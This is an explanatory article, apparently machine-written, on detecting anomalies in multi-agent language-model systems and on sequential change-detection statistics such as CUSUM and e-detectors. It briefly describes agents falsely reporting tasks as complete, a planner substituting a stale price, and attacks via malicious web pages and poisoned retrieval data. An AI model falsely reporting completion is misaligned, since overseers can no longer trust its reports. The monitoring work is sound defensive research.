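# Real-time anomaly detection in systems of language-model agents, and how to make alarms understandable to overseers

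## What is being monitored, and what counts as an anomaly?

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task in steps. It reads text, chooses an action (such as sending a message, searching the web or running code), gets the result and continues from there. In a multi-agent system, several agents work together by exchanging messages or sharing tools, memory or an environment. Companies use agents for customer support and software development, and researchers use them to simulate economies. According to *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), systems with several agents cost more to maintain than single agents and can fail in ways that arise from the agents' interaction.

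Anomaly detection is older than language-model agents. Banks use it on card payments, and engineers use it on server logs. A program called the monitor compares new activity with a baseline, which is a record or model of normal behaviour, and raises an alarm when the two differ too much. In real-time detection, the alarm comes while the work is still going on. A person called the overseer then has to judge the alarm and decide what to do.

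A baseline for normal behaviour is harder to establish for agents than for ordinary software. A payroll program given the same input twice does the same thing twice, whereas an agent may word its answer differently, pick another tool or take twice as many steps and still do the job properly. The monitor therefore has to estimate the range of normal behaviour from earlier runs.

### A run with three agents

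Suppose an office manager asks a system to order printer toner from the cheapest of three suppliers, for at most €200. A planner divides up the work, a researcher looks up prices, and an executor uses the purchasing system. Each recorded action is a step, and the steps of one run, in order, form a trace. The figures in this trace are invented.

| Step | Start (s) | Sender → receiver | Action | Tokens | Latency (s) | Error | Similarity to request |
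|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | planner → researcher | message | 310 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.4 | researcher → web | search | 140 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 3.9 | researcher → web | open page | 1,850 | 2.8 | 0 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 4.0 | planner → executor | message | 220 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 6.2 | executor → purchasing | open form | 95 | 4.6 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 7.1 | researcher → planner | message | 420 | 3.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
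| 7 | 11.0 | planner → executor | message | 180 | 1.7 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 13.0 | executor → purchasing | place order | 120 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.71 |

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and latency is the time a step took. The error flag is 1 when a step fails, as at step 5, when the order form timed out. That failure did no harm because the executor got through at step 8.

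The last column comes from a text embedding. A small separate model turns the text of a step into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025), a monitoring framework tested on seven multi-agent applications, uses a common embedding model that produces lists of 384 numbers. The column shows the cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), between the list u for the step and the list v for the manager's request. Treated as vectors, the two lists have a similarity of 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

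Names must also be converted to numbers, usually as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position that stands for the name. The toner run has five possible actions, three senders and five receivers. With the token count, latency, error flag and 384-number embedding added, each step becomes a list of 5 + 3 + 5 + 3 + 384 = 400 numbers. In raw units the token counts would outweigh everything else, so a monitor first rescales each number by its own history: z = (x − μ)/σ, where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation in the baseline. If page-opening steps have averaged 1,700 tokens with a standard deviation of 400, step 3 has a z of about 0.4, which is unremarkable. After rescaling, however, the error flag has little influence because 384 of the 400 numbers describe the text. Solomon and colleagues use one model for execution figures, another for text, and a third that works on compressed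 versions of both.

Many monitors also summarise an agent's whole contribution before they score it. The LumiMAS list includes the longest pause between an agent's steps, the number of failed tool calls, the ratio of tokens read to tokens written, and the entropy of the agent's actions. The entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each action's share of the agent's steps. The researcher in the toner run took three different actions once each, so its entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, compared with zero for an agent that repeats one action.

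### Windows, late events and order

A stream has no natural end, so a monitor cuts it into windows and computes the number of steps, number of errors and mean latency for each. Windows can follow one another without overlap, or slide forward a little at a time so that each step falls into several. Short windows let the monitor react quickly but hold few steps, and a loop that takes a minute to repeat may never show up in a five-second window.

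Systems often send the record of a step only when the step ends, so the number of steps in a window depends on whether they are counted by start time or by arrival time. With five-second windows and the start times in the table, the toner run has four steps in the first window, two in the second and two in the third, so it seems to slow down. Counted by arrival time, the windows have two, two and four steps, and the run seems to speed up. Counting by start time is better, but it requires waiting for late records. A grace period of two seconds is enough here, because the first window then closes at 7.0 seconds and the record of step 3 arrives at 6.7. Each second of grace adds a second to the detection delay, the time between a change and the alarm it causes.

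If the supplier's page had hung for half a minute, the record of step 3 would have arrived well after its window closed. The monitor could then drop the record, reopen the old window and correct its figures, or count the step in the current window and accept some distortion. Dropping late records is a poor default for security work, because a monitor should notice steps that take unusually long. Records that never arrive are even harder to handle. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for machine-recorded data, pointed out in a November 2026 blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

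When agents work at the same time, it can also be hard to tell the order of their steps. Steps 3 and 4 started a tenth of a second apart, and the clocks on two machines can differ by more than that, so the timestamps do not show which step came first. For most purposes the order does not matter, because neither step could have influenced the other. The monitor can be certain of causal order, because a message is sent before it is received and each agent takes its steps in sequence. Step 6 comes after step 3 because the researcher took both, and step 7 comes after step 6 because the planner was waiting for the price. Steps 3 and 4 have no such link, so a detector that treats "3, then 4" as normal and "4, then 3" as strange will raise alarms over differences in scheduling.

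The usefulness of a baseline of step order depends on the system's design. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares agents that take turns in a fixed cycle with agents under a central orchestrator, which decides each time which agent does what. In a fixed cycle, the path is the same in every run, so a departure can be traced directly to a part of the loop. Under an orchestrator, the path varies with the task, and the monitor has to reconstruct it from the records.

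### Anomalies, failures, attacks and violations

An anomaly is a departure from the baseline, so the term describes how common a behavior is, not whether it is bad. The toner example shows how poorly one can predict the other.

- A failure is a result that does not meet the task. If the researcher always forgets to add tax, the orders come out over budget week after week, and nothing about them is unusual.
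- A policy violation breaks a rule. If the company requires a second signature and the executor has never once asked for it, the violation is part of the baseline.
- An attack is somebody's deliberate interference. A supplier's page with a false price can lead to a wrong order through a trace that looks like any other.
- Harmless novelty is unusual and fine, e.g. a new supplier whose catalogue page happens to be five times as long as the others.

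Some papers define "anomaly" differently. Wang and colleagues count anything before, during or after execution that interrupts the task or keeps the system from completing it properly. They start from a narrower definition from earlier work on tracing failures. Let σ be the trace of a run, let f(σ) be 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let g(σ, i) be the run with step i replaced by a correct one. Step i is the anomalous step if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1, meaning that the run failed but would have succeeded if that one step had been correct.

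This definition works well for a post-mortem, but a live monitor cannot apply it, because f has no value until the run is over and g requires somebody to repair a step and run the rest again. It also misses runs in which either of two mistakes would have caused the failure by itself, since correcting only one doesn't prevent it. The statistical sense of "anomaly" is the usable one for real-time work, so an alarm shows only that something is unusual, and somebody still has to find out whether it is wrong.

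Identifying the cause of an anomaly can be difficult even with the full log, because an agent misled by an attacker leaves much the same text as one that hallucinates (makes things up). LumiMAS passes suspicious logs to a language model that sorts them by cause, and Solomon and colleagues report that this model tends to label deliberate attacks as hallucinations.

### Point, contextual and collective anomalies

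A point anomaly is a single observation that is unusual on its own. If the researcher opens a page and the step uses 9,000 tokens instead of the usual 1,700, its z-score is about 18, which is enough to call it unusual.

A contextual anomaly is an observation that is strange only given its circumstances. For example, 1,850 tokens is normal for opening a page, but placing an order usually takes about 120, so the same count there suggests that the executor has put something into the order form that does not belong. A detector that pools the token counts of all steps misses this, so each action, agent, or other context needs its own baseline.

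A collective anomaly is a set of observations that are unremarkable one by one and strange together. The simplest kind stays within one agent: opening the order form is normal, and opening it twelve times in a row is not. In a multi-agent system the set can also run across agents, and then no baseline for an individual agent will contain it. Suppose that 1,000 earlier toner runs turned out like this:

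| | Executor places an order | Executor places no order |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher finds a price | 880 | 20 |
| Researcher finds no price | 0 | 100 |

In a new run, the researcher reports finding no price. The planner, which is instructed to finish the job, takes last month's price from memory and passes it on, and the executor orders at that price. A monitor with one baseline per agent would not flag this run, because the researcher finds no price in 10% of runs, the planner passes on a price in 88%, and the executor places an order in 88%. The combination is anomalous because no run on record pairs a missing price with an order, whereas about 88 in 1,000 would if the researcher's result and the executor's action were independent.

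He et al. attribute failures of this kind to ambiguous roles, inconsistent intermediate states, or misunderstandings that build up from one agent to the next, and note that no single agent need appear malicious. They therefore split detection into three tasks: checking whether the final output violates the user's intent, tracing a fault to one agent or tool, and reconstructing a fault that spreads over several agents and rounds.

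However, learning which combinations are normal takes a lot of data. A pairing that occurs in 0.3% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 1,000 runs, so an empty cell in the table suggests that a pairing is unusual but doesn't prove it. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of agents. Twenty agents form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each has its own normal behavior.

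### What the monitor has access to

Monitors differ in how much of the agents' activity they can read, and there are roughly four levels.

Telemetry is the data automatically recorded about a run, such as token counts, latency, errors and tool names. It is easy to collect and contains none of the users' text. In the run with last month's price, telemetry shows about eight ordinary steps.

Messages are the text that agents send to one another and to their tools. The contradiction becomes visible at this level, because the researcher's message reports no price but the planner's next message contains one.

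Written reasoning is the text that many models produce before they act. It might include the planner's decision to fall back on memory, which would explain the contradiction. Operators do not always have access to this text, and it may not accurately describe how the model arrived at an action.

Activations are the internal numbers a model computes as it runs. A small classifier called a probe can sometimes use them to detect a property that the text does not reveal. Activations exist only on the machines that run the model, so a company that uses a provider's model over the internet cannot access them.

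In LumiMAS, Solomon and colleagues compared a detector that used only telemetry with one that used only text, which gives some evidence of how much text helps. Half of their test runs were anomalous, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When a malicious web page lured agents into following links over and over, the telemetry detector was right 94% of the time and the text detector 91%. Telemetry is enough to catch this attack because the attack uses extra time and tokens. When they planted false information in the database from which agents retrieve documents, the telemetry detector was right 52% of the time, about as good as guessing, and the text detector 72%. For biased answers, the figures were 59% and 61%, so access to the text doesn't guarantee detection. Solomon and colleagues suggest that biased and unbiased logs may look alike, since the bias comes from the model's training.

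All four levels concern the agents, and the agents can be wrong about the world. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, sometimes with hostile intent, with agents that had email accounts, file access and the ability to run commands. In several cases the agents reported a task as complete when the state of the system contradicted the report. A monitor that reads only messages will log these cases as successes. Comparing the executor's "order placed" message with the purchasing system's list of orders is a simple check that catches false reports, which more access to the model may not reveal.

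### The recording standard in 2026

Anomaly detection requires the agents' software to record what the agents do in a format the monitor can parse. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, argues for a shared format on practical grounds, because if every vendor uses its own field names, a company that changes its analysis tool has to instrument its agents again.

The main candidate is a set of conventions from the OpenTelemetry project. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a set of named attributes. A span can point to the parent span that started it, and these pointers supply much of the causal order that clocks cannot establish. The conventions name the operations: `chat` for a model call, `execute_tool` for a tool call and `invoke_agent` for an agent call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* also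 includes `invoke_workflow`.

A monitor can count on only some attributes being recorded. When one agent calls another, OpenTelemetry requires the name of the operation and of the model's provider, and an error type if the operation failed. The agent's name, its identifier and the conversation's identifier are required only when available. Token counts are recommended but not required. Message text and system instructions are opt-in, so they are absent unless the operator turns them on. A record of the toner run can therefore follow the conventions in full and still lack the token column and everything a monitor would need to compute the similarity column.

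Identifying the sender and receiver also depends on good practice. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, advises that each agent have its own name and that the calling agent, rather than the one it calls, record the `invoke_agent` span. The hand-off from planner to researcher then appears as an explicit event. If an agent's name is missing, Honeycomb's display lists it as "Unknown", and overseers can no longer build a separate baseline for each agent.

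The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026) lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 reorganised how chat history is recorded, because logging one event per message had produced too many records in long conversations and made them hard to search. It also renamed the attribute for the model's provider. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens, which measures how much a model reasoned but does not reveal the content. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions into a separate repository. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), that repository still had the status "Development" and no official release as of 21 August. Wang also notes that support for recording message content varies between programming languages. The spans do not expose a model's private reasoning. When an update renames or splits a field, the stream changes even though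 the agents have not, and a monitor that does not store the version with its baseline will report the update as an anomaly.

### Detection during the run, and how to score it

A real-time detector has to decide quickly and without seeing what happens next, whereas a detector run afterwards has the whole trace, the outcome and no time limit. In the toner run with last month's price, the key record is step 7, the planner's message to the executor, which arrives at 12.7 seconds. The executor starts to place the order at 13.0. The five-second window that contains step 7 cannot close before 15.0, so the monitor has to score the step individually to raise an alarm in time. The combined LumiMAS detector needs 0.057 seconds on average for a decision, and the fastest of the language-model judges that Solomon and colleagues compared it with needs about 8.4. That judge would reach its verdict around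 21.1 seconds, about seven seconds after the order had gone through, unless the system holds risky steps until the verdict is in.

The figure of 0.057 seconds covers only the computation once the input is ready. Some inputs, such as an agent's total duration and the length of its final output, do not exist until the agent has finished its part, so the time from a fault to an alarm can be much longer.

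Detectors also differ in what they learn from. An unsupervised detector learns from unlabelled runs on the assumption that most are normal, so a common fault becomes part of its baseline. Other detectors learn only from examples that somebody has checked and found normal. For LumiMAS, which is of this kind, Solomon and colleagues simulated over 2,000 normal runs for each application and trained an autoencoder, a model that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. The anomaly score is the mean squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, because a model trained only on normal runs should rebuild abnormal ones badly. With a few labelled anomalies, a developer can choose a sensible threshold for such a score. If every run is labelled, the developer can train an ordinary classifier, which tends to be good at detecting the kinds of fault in its training data but may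 miss new ones.

In practice the levels overlap. Solomon and colleagues trained their models on normal runs alone, but they set the alarm threshold with 200 labelled runs, half of them anomalous. An operator who has never seen a fault in a new system could not set a threshold this way.

A true positive is an alarm for a real anomaly, and a false positive is an alarm for a normal case. Precision is the share of alarms that are true positives, recall is the share of anomalies that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that raise one. For example, a detector might give three anomalous runs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four normal runs scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If scores above 0.45 raise an alarm, the detector produces two true positives and one false positive, and misses one anomaly. Precision and recall are both 2/3, and the false-positive rate is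 1/4.

All three numbers change with the threshold. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It measures how often a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, with ties counting half. The seven runs form twelve pairs of one anomaly and one normal case, and the anomaly scores higher in eleven, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

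Precision also depends on how common anomalies are. The combined LumiMAS detector has an average precision of 0.752, recall of 0.768 and false-positive rate of 0.267 in tests where half the runs were anomalous. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same in a deployment where 1% of runs were anomalous, the detector would catch about 8 of the 10 anomalies in 1,000 runs and raise about 264 false alarms. Precision would drop from 75% to about 3%. AUROC doesn't reflect this drop, because it compares one anomalous run with one normal run, regardless of how many there are of each.

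## How does a monitor decide that a stream has changed?

Precision, recall and AUROC measure how well a detector judges individual cases, but many faults appear only as a change in the stream. If a purchasing system used to time out on 5% of calls and now times out on 20%, no single time-out is unusual. The monitor has to detect the increase quickly, without raising alarms over chance runs of time-outs. Statisticians call this sequential change detection, and they developed much of the theory for factory inspection.

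### The problem and its error measures

Let xₙ be the number that the monitor reads at step n. Up to step ν, these numbers follow a distribution f₀, and from step ν + 1 they follow a different distribution f₁. Nobody knows the change point ν in advance, and the change may never happen. The monitor raises its alarm at a step τ, and it can use only x₁ to xₙ to decide whether to raise it at step n.

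Four quantities describe how well this works. The symbol ∞ marks a stream in which nothing ever changes.

- The average run length is E∞[τ], the mean number of steps until a false alarm.
- The detection delay is τ − ν. Its average, E[τ − ν | τ > ν], covers only the cases in which the monitor had not already raised a false alarm.
- The probability of a false alarm over a fixed horizon of m steps is P∞(τ ≤ m).
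- The probability of a false alarm over the whole stream is P∞(τ < ∞).

A detector with a long average run length can still raise a false alarm early. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that for a broad class of detectors with a guaranteed average run length of A, the probability of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/A. With A = 10,000, this bound allows up to a 10% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 steps. Over an endless stream, a detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm.

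The choice of x, the measured quantity, matters as much as the choice of method. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) proves that if x has the same distribution before and after the change, no test based on x can do better than chance. Song calls this representation blindness. For example, error flags stay the same when a supplier starts to post false prices.

### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

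A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time it is run. If the monitor runs it at every step on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm after n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% after 10 steps and 99.4% after 100. The average run length, which is the average number of steps until a false alarm, is 20. Tests on overlapping windows share most of their data, so their false alarms cluster and the chance of at least one grows more slowly, though it still grows as the monitor keeps running.

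*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured false alarms in the monitoring of a language model that grades another system's output. The grader repeatedly rescored a fixed set of items that people had already labelled, and after each new score a z-test at the 5% level checked the gap between the grader and the people. Li describes this procedure as the usual industry practice. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

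A sequential method has to set its threshold for the whole series of looks, and there are several ways to do that.

### Shewhart charts

The Shewhart chart, one of the earliest methods, compares only the latest observation with a fixed limit. In its general form, it raises an alarm when the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) exceeds a threshold b. The ratio is positive when x is more probable under f₁, the distribution after the change, than under f₀, the distribution before it.

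A tool call either fails or succeeds, so a chart on single calls would have to raise an alarm at every error or at none. The usual remedy is to count errors in batches. For example, a chart might raise an alarm when a batch of 20 calls has six or more errors. At an error rate of 5%, about one batch in 3,000 reaches six errors, so the average run length is about 61,000 calls. If the error rate rises to 20%, each batch has a 20% chance of reaching six errors, and the average delay is about five batches, or 102 calls. Lowering the limit to five errors shortens the average delay to 54 calls but cuts the average run length to about 7,800.

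The chart's weakness is that it does not carry evidence over from one batch to the next. At a normal error rate of 5%, five errors in each of four successive batches would be extremely unlikely, yet a chart with a limit of six would raise no alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, report that, for a given false-alarm rate, the chart maximises the probability of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. It therefore suits large, sudden changes, such as a page that uses 9,000 tokens instead of 1,700.

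### CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, in 1954 to use earlier observations. At step n, the evidence that k was the first step after the change is the sum ℓ(xₖ) + … + ℓ(xₙ). The true k is unknown, so CUSUM takes the largest such sum over all possible k, counting "no change yet" as zero.

This maximum is easy to update. When xₙ arrives, every candidate's sum goes up or down by the same amount ℓ(xₙ), so the best earlier candidate stays ahead of the others. The only question is whether its sum is still above zero. If W is the maximum, then

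Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches the threshold b. It has to store only one number between steps.

The procedure works because ℓ has a negative mean before the change and a positive mean after it, so W stays near zero in normal operation and climbs after a change. The mean after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(f₁‖f₀), the average evidence for the change from one observation, measured in nats. If the score's mean is not negative before the change, W can reach the threshold even when nothing has changed. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which concerns radio signals, corrects such a score by subtracting the midpoint of its expected values before and after the change.

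Gary Lorden proposed in 1971 to judge a procedure by its worst-case average delay, taken over every possible change point and every possible sequence of observations before it. He proved that among procedures with the same guaranteed average run length, CUSUM approaches the smallest possible worst-case delay as the run length grows. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal at any run length, though Xie and colleagues note that this holds for a slightly modified version of the recursion. For long run lengths, the delay is approximately ln(average run length)/D(f₁‖f₀).

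These proofs assume that the operator knows both f₀ and f₁, that observations are independent, and that the stream switches once from f₀ to f₁ and stays there. Lorden's measure is also pessimistic. The preferred measure in *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of Lorden's work, is the average delay given no false alarm, for every possible change point. CUSUM is close to optimal by that measure too when the run length is long.

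### An error rate that rises from 5% to 20%

Let each step be one tool call, with independent outcomes. Before the change 5% of calls fail, and afterwards 20% do. The log-likelihood ratio has two possible values:

- An error adds ln(0.20/0.05) = ln 4 ≈ 1.386.
- A success adds ln(0.80/0.95) ≈ −0.172.

One error therefore outweighs about eight successes. Over eight calls with three errors, W develops like this:

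| Call | Outcome | Change | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.172 | 0 |
| 2 | success | −0.172 | 0 |
| 3 | error | +1.386 | 1.386 |
| 4 | success | −0.172 | 1.214 |
| 5 | error | +1.386 | 2.601 |
| 6 | success | −0.172 | 2.429 |
| 7 | success | −0.172 | 2.257 |
| 8 | error | +1.386 | 3.643 |

A threshold of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.21 guarantees an average of at least 10,000 calls between false alarms. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a short proof that a threshold of b guarantees an average of at least eᵇ calls. With the threshold at 9.21, seven errors in a row are enough for an alarm (7 × 1.386 = 9.70), but six are not.

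In normal operation, each call changes the running sum by an average of 0.05 × 1.386 − 0.95 × 0.172 ≈ −0.094. After the change, the average is 0.20 × 1.386 − 0.80 × 0.172 ≈ +0.140. At that rate, the sum takes about 66 calls to reach 9.21. The toner run in the previous section contained four tool calls, so the monitor would need about 16 such orders to detect the change. It would average at least 2,500 orders between false alarms.

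The reset at zero keeps the delay short. Without it, the sum would fall to about −94 over 1,000 normal calls, and after the change it would take about 670 calls just to return to zero.

The guarantee of 10,000 is also very cautious. A standard approximation puts the true average run length in this example near 190,000 calls, because W usually falls back to zero many times before it reaches the threshold, and then overshoots it. An operator who is sure of the 5% baseline could lower the threshold to about 6.3, which would keep the run length around 10,000 and cut the delay to about 45 calls. Even at the cautious threshold, CUSUM has a longer run length and a shorter delay than the Shewhart chart with a limit of six errors, which had a run length of 61,000 calls and a delay of 102. *GeomHerd* (2026), a paper on herding in simulated markets, makes a similar comparison on Gaussian noise with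 a slowly drifting mean. At matched false-alarm rates, the median delay was 28 steps for CUSUM and 49 for a Shewhart rule, though the paper presents this only as a sanity check.

The 66-call delay applies when the error rate rises to the 20% that the operator assumed. If it rises to 50%, the same monitor needs about 15 calls. If it rises to 12%, the average gain is only 0.015 per call and the delay is around 600. At 10% the average is negative, so W does not tend to climb, even though errors have doubled. The operator should therefore set f₁ to the smallest change worth an alarm. Alternatively, the monitor can try many values of f₁ and use the best-fitting one or a weighted average, but this takes more computation and requires a new threshold.

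### When the distributions are unknown

Operators rarely know f₀ exactly, and they know even less about f₁. E-processes make a weaker assumption about normal behaviour and still limit false alarms. They are easiest to understand through betting.

An e-process is a quantity that never falls below zero and whose expected value at any stopping time is at most 1 under normal behaviour. One example is the capital of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets on errors at odds that are fair if 5% of calls fail. After each call, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λ(x − 0.05), where x is 1 for an error and 0 for a success, and λ, between 0 and 20, sets the size of the bet. If the chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, is never above 5%, the gambler cannot expect to make money, no matter how λ is chosen from past results or what rule decides when to stop.

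By Ville's inequality, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α under normal behaviour is at most α. A gambler who starts with €1 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. A monitor that raises an alarm at €20 can check the capital after every call, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream is still at most 5%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds when an auditor uses earlier results to choose what to sample next.

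A single gambler detects late changes poorly because the capital tends to dwindle during a long normal period, like the sum without a reset. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, therefore start a new e-process at every step. In the betting picture, a new gambler joins with €1 before each call. After n calls, the gamblers have brought in €n, and under normal behaviour their combined capital averages at most €n. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches €10,000, then the average number of gamblers by that time, and so the average number of calls, must be at least 10,000. The same argument applies to every e-detector, which is any statistic whose expected value at the alarm is no larger than the expected number of steps.

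The CUSUM monitor for tool errors is a special case. With λ ≈ 3.16, an error multiplies the capital by 4 (logarithm 1.386) and a success multiplies it by 0.842 (logarithm −0.172). CUSUM tracks the richest gambler, whose capital cannot exceed the total held by all gamblers, so a threshold of ln(10,000) is safe. Shin and colleagues recommend tracking the total instead of the maximum when both have the same threshold, because the total reaches it at least as early.

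The false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the chance of an error, given the past, never exceeds 5%. It does not need CUSUM's assumptions that observations are independent and that f₁ is correct. A wrong λ makes the monitor slower, but the guarantee still holds. An operator who is unsure which λ to use can run several values and average the results, but picking the value that looks best in hindsight breaks the guarantee.

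The method also works for any bounded score. Shin and colleagues applied it to the point differences in the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball games from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no game ended with a margin above 80 points and that a weak team's average difference was at most −1. With a guaranteed run length of 1,000 games, the detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

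Claims about delay require further assumptions. If observations after the change are independent, Shin and colleagues bound the average delay by ln(A)/g + v/g² + 1, where A is the threshold, g is the mean gain per step and v is its variance. For the tool errors this gives about 87 calls, compared with the rough estimate of 66. CUSUM with known distributions has the smallest possible worst-case delay. An e-detector makes weaker assumptions, so its threshold is generally higher than necessary. Shin and colleagues point out that a tighter threshold requires a stable, known baseline or a good sample of normal data.

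A detector that makes weak assumptions can be more sensitive than one that needs calibration. In Li's experiment, a Page–Hinkley detector, closely related to CUSUM, kept to its false-alarm budget but caught a real update of the grading model only 8% of the time. It also needed separate streams of normal data to set its threshold. An e-process on the same scores needed no such data and caught the update in all 60 runs of the main configuration. The experiment covered one type of change on one set-up, so it doesn't establish that e-processes are generally more sensitive.

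Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm over an endless stream makes later changes slower to detect. The combined starting capital must stay at €1, so later gamblers start with less and less and take longer to reach the threshold. With the starting amounts that Saha and Ramdas suggest and a 5% limit on ever raising a false alarm, the tool-error monitor would need about 124 calls to detect a change at call 10,000 and about 163 for a change at call 1,000,000. The delay of an ordinary CUSUM does not grow like this, so for a service that runs for years, it is usually better to accept an occasional false alarm.

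Unlike a continuous stream, a single agent run ends. *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential testing to such runs, using a verifier model to score the run after each step. It raises an alarm when the scores so far are at least 1/α times as probable among failed runs as among successful ones. If both distributions were known exactly, this rule would stop at most a fraction α of successful runs, so a threshold of 20 would stop at most 5%. In practice, the distributions must be estimated from labelled runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains that calibrating the threshold on data can detect more failures, but the false-alarm limit then holds only with high probability, because an unlucky calibration sample can produce a threshold that allows too many false alarms.

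Saha and Ramdas go further and assume neither the distribution before the change nor the one after it. Their detector computes the evidence against each candidate distribution for normal behaviour and uses the smallest value, so it raises an alarm only when no single candidate fits the whole stream. It needs a normal period for comparison, so it cannot detect a problem that is present from the start, such as tool calls that fail 20% of the time throughout.

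A monitor can also adjust its threshold during operation. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a CUSUM whose threshold moves until a chosen share of steps raises an alarm. As printed, the update rule raises the threshold after every step without an alarm, which is the opposite of what the paper's proof requires. Even with the sign corrected, the threshold would keep rising after a lasting fault until alarms were rare again, so this approach suits short disturbances better than permanent changes.

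### Dependence between successive steps

An agent's steps depend on one another. A failed call, for example, often leads to a retry that fails for the same reason. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that a monitor should treat interactions with a language model as a dependent process and look for changes in the distribution of the next observation given the past. Prompts, retrieved documents and feedback all depend on what came before, so methods that treat observations as interchangeable are hard to justify.

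In the tool-error example, dependence between calls can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the long-run error rate is still 5%, but a call that follows an error fails half the time, because the tool is down or the agent repeats a bad request. A call that follows a success then fails about 2.6% of the time. Runs of seven or more errors start once every 2,560 calls on average, and every such run sets off the CUSUM alarm. The operator expected at least 10,000 calls between false alarms but gets fewer than 2,560 on average, although the error rate has not changed. If calls were independent, the chance of seven given calls all failing would be less than one in a billion.

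The e-detector does not help here if it keeps the same bets, because the chance of an error right after another error is far above 5%, which violates its assumption. The solution is to compare each observation with what is normal in its context. Xie and colleagues describe a generalised CUSUM that replaces f₀(x) and f₁(x) with the conditional distributions of x given the earlier observations. An error after another error is then weak evidence of a change, because half of the calls that follow an error fail in normal operation, while an error after a success is stronger evidence. Under regularity conditions, this version is again close to optimal for long run lengths, with a delay of about ln(average run length)/I, where I is the long-run average evidence per step after the change.

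The operator now has to estimate how each step depends on earlier ones, and an error in that estimate can bring the false alarms back. The operator may also have to re-estimate the baseline from recent data. Agents that share a tool may fail together, which complicates monitoring many streams at once.

### The onset of a hallucination as a change point

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied this theory inside a single generated text. Each observation is a token, and the change point is the first token of a hallucination. The test data were 2,700 texts from RAGTruth, a collection of generated texts in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. Of the 2,700, 943 had at least one hallucination.

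The detectors received 33 numbers for each token: statistics of the text, signals from a model that judges whether one text supports another, and the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its tokens. A change-point model makes sense here because hallucinations tended to persist once they began. About 0.4% of faithful tokens were followed by a hallucinated one, but each hallucinated token had a 91% chance of being followed by another, so hallucinated passages averaged about 11 tokens.

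Itkin estimated that the 33 features supply about 3.5 nats of evidence per hallucinated token. At an average run length of 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is then ln(100)/3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. For this estimate, he simplified by assuming that the features are independent and normally distributed. A different estimator gave 2.8 nats and a minimum delay of 1.6 tokens.

The measured delays were much longer. These are the results for detectors tuned to the same average run length of 100 tokens:

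| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset (tokens) | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, one token at a time | 30.8 | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 | 40% |
| Recurrent network, fixed threshold on its score | 13.4 | 30% |
| Recurrent network, CUSUM on its score | 11.5 | 24% |

A recurrent network updates an internal state with each token, so its score for a token also reflects earlier tokens. For the CUSUM version, Itkin converted the network's probability into log-odds and subtracted a constant to make the result negative on average for faithful tokens and positive for hallucinated ones. A CUSUM that assumed the raw features were normally distributed took about 41 tokens to detect a change, because that assumption fitted the features badly.

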